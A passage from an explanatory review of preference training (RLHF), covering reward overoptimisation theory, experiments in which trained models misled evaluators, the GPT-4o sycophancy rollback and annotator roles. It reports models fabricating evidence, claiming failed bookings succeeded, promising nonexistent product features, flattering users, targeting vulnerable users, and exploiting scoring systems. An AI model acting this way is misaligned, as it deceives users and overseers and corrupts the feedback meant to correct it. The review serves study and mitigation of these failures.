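where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. Letting $K$ grow much faster than $\log(pM)$ therefore risks overoptimisation without any further gain.

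To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 25%. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted equally well, so the data are stronger evidence against growth like $\sqrt M$ than for $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the exact law. They selected or reweighted answers from the starting model without training a policy, and leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

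Their proof also shows that the fall can be prevented by using a reward model that scores each response at its expected reward given the comparisons. Such a model's scores are right on average for any policy the engineer trains, so more optimisation may stop helping but doesn't hurt on average. A response that the comparisons gave no information about would get the average reward. The emoji answer's 6 has no such basis in the comparisons.

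Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold model defines the true reward, so the curves measure only the errors from learning on its labels. Human annotators' limited attention, disagreement or partial view would add further errors.

### Accuracy as a yardstick

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs they rank correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce policies with lower regret, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret. The relationship was closer for best-of-$n$ than for reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from the starting model.

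A perfectly accurate reward model can also train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training signal almost vanishes when the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score. Accuracy can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of responses. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold multiplies this lower bound by ten. In some experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a reward model with a wider spread of scores trained the policy better than the true reward did.

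### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Reward hacking usually means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. It is hard to define formally because every imperfect reward goes wrong somewhere. Under an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and others, a stand-in reward was unhackable only under conditions that in practice required it to equal the true reward up to scale. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead use the starting policy as a reference point. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. They define hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

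In the emoji example the correlation is 0.992, so the reward model is an excellent proxy by this definition. It is also hackable, because without a penalty the policy that maximizes its reward always gives the emoji answer.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Write $J$ and $\hat J$ for a policy's average true and proxy reward, $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ for their standard deviations under the starting policy $\pi_0$, and $c$ for the correlation. For a chatbot,

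$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

At $\beta = 1$ in the table, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.97, and the actual gain is 1.01. At $\beta = 0.5$, the score rises by 2.4, but the guaranteed minimum gain falls just below zero.

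Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the KL penalty with $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This works because the penalty matches the size of the possible error. An error of size $e$ on a response with starting probability $q$ makes $\lambda$ about $e\sqrt q$. Moving a large share $w$ of the policy onto that response makes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ about $w/\sqrt q$, so the penalty is about $we$, the undeserved reward the policy would gain, regardless of $q$. In the example, this penalty gives 98.3% refusals and 1.7% emoji answers, for a true reward of 2.95, while the KL penalty reaches at most about 2.81.

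The guarantee doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues' negative result, because $\lambda$ depends on the correlation between the scores and the true reward. An engineer can only estimate that correlation, and a small sample misses the emoji answers that lower it.

In an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' starting policy earned 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the KL result's variation between runs. They found larger differences in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the starting policy in each action and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Training improved on the starting policy when the penalty applied to the states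 and actions a policy reaches over time, but not when it applied to single actions. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent that uses tools.

### Lower scores where the reward model is unsure

A reward model trained on very few emoji answers could score them cautiously if it had an estimate of its own uncertainty. One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. Engineers have combined these scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In distributional preference learning, the spread of scores instead represents disagreement between annotators.

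Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of possible rewards downward but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

with the average taken over the possible rewards. A large $\beta$ gives the ordinary average, and $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - s^2/2\beta$.

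Suppose four of five reward models score the emoji answer 6, the fifth scores it 0, and all five score refusals and plain answers correctly. At $\beta = 0.3$, training on the average score of 4.8 would produce emoji answers 40% of the time. The formula lowers the score to 0.48, which makes emoji answers very rare. The normal approximation gives −7.2, far below any of the five models' scores. If all five models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to lower the score, so it stays at 6 and the policy gives emoji answers 97% of the time.

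Shared mistakes are therefore the main weakness, and reward models trained on the same comparisons from similar starting networks are likely to share some. Hahami and colleagues add that a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of 71%, and that the method needs uncertainty estimates that match the real errors. Their paper is theoretical and includes no training experiments. It also doesn't establish that uncertainty should lower the score. That result depends on choosing to guard against the worst case, and a Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the formula with the opposite sign, so that uncertainty raises the score.

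Other theory supports using pessimistic reward estimates under some conditions. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu and others, in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves best-of-$n$ sampling in a simplified setting that is not meant to model language realistically. In earlier experiments reviewed by Hahami and colleagues, combining reward scores pessimistically reduced reward hacking, though taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging.

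### How typical is the worst case?

Under Fluri and colleagues' definition, a single bad reward model makes a data distribution unsafe, even if training is unlikely to produce that model. They note that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leave open how far these failures explain errors seen in practice. A network that has learned to score plain harmful answers at 0 will probably give the emoji version a low score too, because the content is the same. But networks do pick up accidental features, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

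The policy also has to produce a wrongly scored response before reinforcement learning can reinforce it, whereas the formula for $\pi^*$ describes training that has run to its optimum. In 31,000 sampled answers, the number of prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a style with a starting probability of one in a thousand would appear about 31 times. A style with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear, and the proof works most easily for these very rare responses. In both Gao and colleagues' and Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation improved the true reward.

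Users can search more widely than training does. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try hundreds of phrasings and languages, and needs only one that the training data missed. Fluri and colleagues suggest that error-regret mismatch may be one reason jailbreaks are so hard to remove, but they have not tested whether particular jailbreaks come from errors in a reward model.

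## Have the predicted failures appeared in language models trained by experimenters?

Gao et al. and Laidlaw et al. trained language models with a larger reward model standing in for the annotators, so their experiments could not show what happens when annotators misjudge. Other researchers have trained on feedback from real or simulated people who judge hastily or see too little, and several found more deception after training. Fewer changed only the supposed cause, for example what the annotator can see, and checked whether the deception went away. Without that check, a badly trained reward model could explain the result equally well.

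### Wrong answers that people accept

The best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. It used models that are small by today's standards. In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for algorithm problems.

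The team tried two reward models for the question-answering task. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming task had no reward model. Instead, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

After training, 35 people judged answers with the passage in front of them and had three minutes per answer. Another 10 students judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The outputs' correctness barely changed after RLHF, but evaluators approved more of them. The column on wrong answers covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Changes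 are in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Approval | Annotators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.4 | +0.1 |

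The last two columns restate the results in Lang and colleagues' terms. A correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, and approval stands for how good the answer looks. Approval minus correctness equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, and the annotators' error rate equals their sum. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the changes in approval and error rate determine the changes in both errors. In all three cases the answers looked better and annotators overestimated them more, which is deceptive inflation relative to the starting model. Underestimation hardly fell in any of them, so there is no sign of overjustification.

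The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on their own tests. One program from a trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

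Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models improved at the tasks, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often than those of models trained with ordinary RLHF. This suggests the cause is the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself. But a reward can be imperfect because annotators misjudge answers or because the reward model lacks information the annotators had.

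### A reward model that never saw the story

Two years later, the second explanation looks stronger for the question-answering task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the original code that both reward models received a question, two possible answers and an argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against it.

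The language model was missing most of the passage too, because the code kept only about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If a model cannot know the answer and the judge cannot check it, the model can gain reward only by arguing well.

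Here the people had the passage and the reward model did not, which makes the passage a hidden context. The reward model could learn only how convincing an argument tends to be, averaged over all the passages the argument might refer to. This failure differs from the one Lang and colleagues describe, in which the annotator lacks information.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full passage for both models, a newer language model (Llama 3.1) that could read that much text, and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly while the reward went up. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, which suggests that the newer model or the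 prompting also matters.

They did not repeat the study with people, the more striking half of the original work. The corrected model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested how convincing those answers are. They also did not rerun the programming task, where a faulty reward model could not explain the result. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense programs that people found hard to read.

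In a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because people with limited time cannot check long texts either. The second point would be stronger if their own annotators had judged without the passage. The experiment is still good evidence that RLHF can produce a model that misleads people, but weak evidence that this happened because annotators were rushed.

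### Users who cannot see the failed booking

The critics do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped lead an earlier experiment on this incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model produced the users' ratings. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs ratings but no comparisons.

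One task closely resembles the terminal examples of Lang and colleagues. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the chatbot calls a booking tool that returns an error the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. Over a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if it had never called the tool. This is another case of deceptive inflation relative to the model before training.

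When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

The experiment had no condition in which users could see the tool's error, so it does not show that seeing the error would have prevented the lie. Elsewhere in the paper, simulated users in therapy-like conversations saw everything the chatbot wrote and still rewarded it for encouraging drug use or violence, because the experimenters had designed them to like such answers. The reward itself is wrong in that case, as it is under a misspecified choice model, and no information is hidden from the users.

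The team designed how users would react, so their results show how readily training finds an exploitable reaction but don't measure how common such reactions are. Training found these reactions quickly, even though it started from a safety-trained model and explored only by random sampling. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Training runs that vary what the evaluator sees

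Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, made the missing comparison, again with simulated people. Their chatbot advises a shopper who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can read a table of each product's features, but the shopper sees only what the chatbot says before buying something or leaving. Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the evaluator, and each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

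The experimenters varied when the evaluator rated the conversation. Under immediate feedback, the evaluator rated it as soon as it ended. Under hindsight feedback, the evaluator first learned part or all of the purchase's outcome. The experimenters scored the true outcome separately: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with less for overpaying. For example, if a shopper needs an 8K television and none is on offer, an honest chatbot disappoints the shopper and earns 0, while one that promises 8K pleases the shopper and earns −1.

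When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, user satisfaction rose steadily but the true outcome fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With partial hindsight, both measures improved and the model correctly said that no product qualified. With full hindsight, the two measures rose together. The same contrast between immediate and hindsight feedback appeared when Llama-3-8B gave restaurant recommendations and course advice.

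The two groups shared the model, the task and the training method, so a badly tuned algorithm is an unlikely explanation. This comparison is the clearest evidence that limited information causes deceptive inflation in a language model, although the evaluator was simulated. The team also reports better outcomes and higher satisfaction among real participants who used the hindsight-trained model, but they tested the finished chatbot and did not supply its training feedback.

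Another way to let the evaluator see more is to train a second model to inspect the agent's work. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Gemma3 and Qwen3 agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters for their final outcome. A monitor read the agent's whole record and tried to expose deception, and a fixed language model checked the monitor's claims. The agent lost reward for each claim this verifier confirmed.

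The penalty must be large enough to cancel the apparent advantage of hiding errors over logging them. In the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, that advantage was 1. The installation fails half the time, so a penalty above 2 for each exposed failure removes it. Li and colleagues prove a stricter general condition, in which the expected penalty must exceed the extra overestimation that deception brings. That is 1.5 here, so the penalty for each exposed failure must be above 3. The verifier can make mistakes, provided its average error on any claim stays below half the reward for a correct claim.

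Their method beat the strongest competitor by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at succeeding without deception in search and shopping tasks. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably weaker than the agent. Deception therefore earned less reward once a monitor in the training loop could detect it. But the method adds a penalty as well as monitoring, so its results separate the two effects less cleanly than the hindsight feedback results do.

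### Before and after preference training

Other studies compare models before and after preference training without changing what evaluators see. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports how often Llama-3-8B made baseless, explicitly positive claims. The rate rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after it when the truth was unknown to the model, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was unfavourable. The paper concludes that RLHF amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown. This holds in percentage points (64 against 56) but not as a ratio, since the first rate quadrupled and the second grew almost sixfold. Both increases are large and in the direction that deceptive inflation predicts, but the comparison can't show which flaw in the feedback produced them.

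Results for other kinds of dishonesty are mixed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measured how much a model's statements led its conversation partner to hold false beliefs. Instruction-tuned models deceived less than base models in two cooperative tasks, by as much as 70% in a conversation about nutrition and 24% in one about charity. They often deceived more in negotiations over housing or dividing up goods. The direction of the change depended on what the task rewards. But instruction tuning combines training on example answers with preference training, so RLHF may not be responsible for all of these changes.

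*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied fake compliance, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a deliberately useless answer. It compared six public checkpoints, some trained only on example answers and some also with direct preference optimisation. The models trained only on example answers faked compliance slightly more, but the difference was well within chance ($p = 0.44$). If the test used six checkpoints in total, even perfect separation between the groups would have given a $p$-value of at least 0.1, so the test could not have detected an effect at the usual threshold. Fake compliance is also very different from the failures in the theory, since nothing suggests that annotators mistook useless answers for good ones.

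### Judging only the finished product

An evaluator can also judge a result correctly and still be unable to say what went wrong. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, had an agent built on Claude write programs that arrange a house, trees and cars in a 3D scene. A person commented after seeing only the rendered picture, and the agent saved the functions that worked to use in later rounds. Three groups received instructions of increasing detail, and each failed all ten of its runs, always because objects overlapped or placement failed.

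The cause was a collision check. When the agent included the ground in the check, every object appeared to collide with something, the program timed out, and trees or cars were missing from the picture. After the person pointed out the missing objects, the agent left both the ground and the house out of the check, and objects overlapped. When the person complained about the overlap, the agent put the ground back in. A fourth group had instructions to exclude the ground, and all three attempts succeeded within three rounds.

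This study tests neither of the failures Lang and colleagues predicted, because the person neither overestimated nor underestimated the scene, and nobody updated the model's weights. Wang and Wang take the result as evidence that the person needed to see more than the picture. However, the fourth group received the solution, not a better view, so the study doesn't show whether a person who saw the program's timeout messages would have worked it out. The agent also treated each comment as an isolated correction, so a better memory of earlier comments might have stopped the cycle without extra information. The study had one evaluator and one task.

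Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what an evaluator misses when it sees only an agent's request and final reply. The evaluators were language models, which increasingly replace annotators. The test used 100 correct runs of a simulated refund desk and 300 copies with one fault each, such as a refund issued without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged.

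On those four kinds of fault, a 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs exactly as often because its input was the same for both. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Nobody trained an agent on these verdicts, so the study shows an opportunity for deceptive inflation but not the failure itself. An agent rewarded by the reply-only judge would gain nothing by checking eligibility, and if the check took effort or sometimes blocked a refund, training would favour skipping it. The faults were also artificial. When Mohammadi let a model run the desk in 60 episodes, the automatic checks flagged 13, and all 13 had stopped too early, which does change the reply.

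Seeing every step did not guarantee that the judge would catch a fault. When the fault was an invented promise in the reply, the judge caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, every time. It caught the other three wordings in only one of 42 cases, and in 11 of its misses it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

### Needless length and overjustification

None of these experiments was designed to test overjustification, in which a model gives up real performance to show its work. Padded answers are the obvious place to look for it. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Prasann Singhal and others in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality.

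But answers may also be long because annotators like long answers, or because the reward model has learned length as a crude sign of quality. An experiment could separate these explanations from overjustification by automatically showing annotators the full record of the model's work. Padding meant to prove the work was done should then shrink, while padding that pleases annotators or exploits the reward model should remain.

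### Users who differ

The prediction that RLHF ranks responses by Borda count is also untested in a trained language model. In their helpful-and-harmless experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model but did not use it to train a language model. The nearest training result comes from Williams and colleagues, who made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy task easy to exploit. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

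With a single pooled reward, the other users would have outweighed the vulnerable 2%. The vulnerable users influenced training because each conversation began with a description of the user, which an ordinary reward model would not have seen. The model could tell from the description who was vulnerable, so training could satisfy both groups separately. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the one before training. The team notes that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer.

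An experiment could test the Borda prediction directly by keeping the same annotators and changing which responses they compare. In the example about quitting a job, the trained policy should switch from the balanced answer to the blunt one when refusals fall below 20% of the sample. If it did not switch, the next step would be to check whether the experiment met the theorem's assumptions.

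## How do the theorems' assumptions compare with preference training at AI companies?

Companies describe how they train on preferences in research papers, system cards for new models, and reports written after something has gone wrong. Two of the fullest descriptions of annotators are in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's research on its helpful and harmless data, both published in 2022. Coyne shows in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that the two companies wanted different things from their annotators.

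OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They supplied the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also measured how often applicants for the annotation work agreed with them, and counted agreement below 75% against an applicant. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The researchers chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not screen them for agreement, although they banned a few who did very poor work. They hoped that a varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

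Someone whose honest judgements differ from the researchers' on 30% of questions would fall below OpenAI's cutoff. This filter removes some disagreement before training begins, so the reward model has less hidden context to average over, but the people it averages over resemble the designers more than they resemble the public. Anthropic's approach kept more of the disagreement in the data.

### Where the reward comes from now

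By 2025 OpenAI was combining several reward signals when it updated the models in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers first train a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning with the reward signals. In choosing the signals, they consider whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a relative weight, and OpenAI acknowledges that the signals and their weights shape the models' behaviour.

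Some of these scores come from AI judges, usually called graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes them in its review of an OpenAI incident report, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which then inform the reward. Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, has a language model apply a list of written principles to responses. Coyne notes that AI feedback costs much less than human feedback, and that early studies found it worked about as well or better on benchmarks. A written standard can also enter the trained model's own reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, these models can reason about the company's safety policies while answering a potentially unsafe prompt.

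Outsiders can compare the kinds of signal companies use with the theorems' assumptions, but they can seldom compare the data. OpenAI's account does not give the signals' weights or explain how a thumbs-up becomes a number. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on their openness, marks at least one item on data acquisition "Not disclosed".

### Several signals and their scales

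The results on identifiability concern one reward learned from comparisons. They leave a free constant for each prompt, which cancels in training, and in some versions a free scale, which the engineer can offset with the KL coefficient $\beta$. Suppose now that the reward is a weighted sum of several signals,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y),$$

and replace each signal by an equivalent one, $a_k r_k(x,y) + c_k(x)$. The sum becomes

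$$\sum_k w_k a_k\, r_k(x,y) + \sum_k w_k c_k(x).$$

The second part is a single number for each prompt, so it still cancels. Unless the scales $a_k$ are all equal, they don't cancel, because they change how much each signal counts relative to the others, and no choice of $\beta$ can undo that.

Suppose one signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a second signal, based on user ratings, scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$. Multiplying the second signal's scores by 1.5 would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, even though the second signal's own ranking of answers would not change.

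More consistent annotators produce wider reward gaps, so engineers who add reward signals together have to normalise the scores or adjust the weights until the results look right. Comparisons alone cannot determine the correct trade-off. Some signals do not have to be inferred. For example, if a program checks whether a sum is right, the engineers have chosen the reward themselves, and the remaining question is whether the check measures what they want.

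### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

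The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

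The candid and flattering answers show how this can happen. Suppose two separate changes to the original weights each move four percentage points of weight to the user ratings. After either change alone, the candid answer still leads by $0.76 - 0.72 = 0.04$. After both, the flattering answer leads by $0.84 - 0.72 = 0.12$. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy under the original weights gives the candid answer about seven times as often as the flattering one. After both changes, it gives the flattering answer about three times as often as the candid one. An engineer who tested each change separately would see a somewhat weaker preference for candour and no reversal.

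The checks before release had the same bias as the new signal. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model that had just been trained on users' approval. Because the test measured approval, it could not reveal that training on approval was the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy to compare with their reports. It released the update because users responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

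OpenAI attributed a failure among real users to a feedback signal, which is evidence the laboratory experiments could not provide. Its account is weaker evidence about causes than the best of those experiments, because OpenAI changed several things together and did not describe a training run that removed only the thumbs signal. The company also said only that user feedback likely had an effect, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

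Users could read every word of the answers, unlike the annotator of the terminal log, who could not see all of the model's work. The closest match in the theory is a misspecified choice model. OpenAI treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer, but some users pressed it because the answer agreed with them.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the first days after the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the hindsight feedback that worked in the simulated shop, and it has the same limit, which is that people may never learn whether an answer helped them. Someone the chatbot encouraged to leave a job may know within a year whether that was good advice, but someone whose anger it validated may never find out that a franker answer would have helped.

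### Scores without a stated cause

Other measurements of bad behaviour come without an explanation from the developer. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested how often current models exploit a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

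These figures show that models from leading companies differ enormously, but not why. One model might have learned to exploit scoring because its training rewarded this, or another company might have trained the habit away. OpenAI found that its more capable reasoning models had become better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and misspecified reward functions, particularly in coding. But this explanation concerns OpenAI's own training runs, and applying it to Gemini or Grok would be a guess.

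### Judges that are language models

The second question, whether people choose as the reward model assumes, partly disappears when a grader produces the score directly. Engineers use the grader's output as the reward, so they don't have to infer one from its choices. They still have to ask whether the score tracks what they want, because a grader can be systematically wrong, just as users can.

When a language model judges pairs of answers and a reward model learns from its verdicts, the fitted reward gaps depend on how often the judge gives each verdict. That frequency depends on the judge's sampling temperature, a setting chosen by an engineer that controls how random its outputs are. Suppose the judge replies with a single word and prefers A to B 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the judge prefers A 88% of the time and the gap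 becomes 2. At a temperature of zero, the judge gives the same verdict every time, and only the order of the answers can be learned from its comparisons. With human annotators, the link between errors and reward gaps is an assumption about psychology, but with a language model an engineer can test it by changing the temperature.

A written standard has a clearer benefit for the third question. If one model applies one set of principles to every answer, this removes much of the hidden context that comes from differences in annotators' instructions and moods. In the Pell Grant example, comparisons could not reveal that the few students who wanted the information wanted it badly. A rule telling the judge to favour answers that mention aid a student may qualify for would solve this problem, but only if whoever wrote the rule already knew how much the grant matters to low-income students. The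 standard therefore moves the decision from the annotators to the people who write it.

Words such as "harmful" still need interpretation. Coyne points out that a model applying a written principle draws on its training text, which may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture of the two. Readers can inspect the principles, but they can't see how much each of these influences shapes the model's interpretation. Anthropic researchers and others have also tried collective constitutional AI, in which a group chosen to be representative picks the principles.

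Training on user ratings reintroduces hidden context. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply them. It did not say in that account which users rate answers, or whether it adjusts for those who never do. This use of ratings is the nearest public counterpart to the theorists' admissions assistant, which learned from its customers. The Borda theorem does not account for memory. A model that remembers a user can adapt its answers to that user, so the outcome need not be a compromise that suits most people. The model trained by Williams and colleagues adapted to users in this way when it singled out the vulnerable 2%.

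Outsiders cannot easily check whether the conditions of the Borda theorem hold. The InstructGPT annotators ranked every response in a set, so they compared every pair within it equally often, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires many annotators' views on each pair, and a reward model trained on few comparisons per prompt has to pool opinions across prompts. Public accounts of later systems do not give enough detail to check either condition.

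### What annotators are for

The theorems all assume a true reward and concern how far the learned one departs from it. Coyne objects that the people who build annotation pipelines have often not decided whose judgement the true reward should represent. He distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, like a small legislature, because they represent the wider population. The table gives his advice for each role and treats the two kinds of evidence separately.

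| Annotators' role | What disagreement means | Whom to recruit | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Noise, which designers may overrule | People who judge as the designers would | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | Mostly noise | People with relevant knowledge | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community | The result to be measured | A representative sample, or people who know its views | Is it offensive to reproduce words from popular songs? |
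| Authority | A dispute that needs a fair rule | A random, representative group | Should a chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

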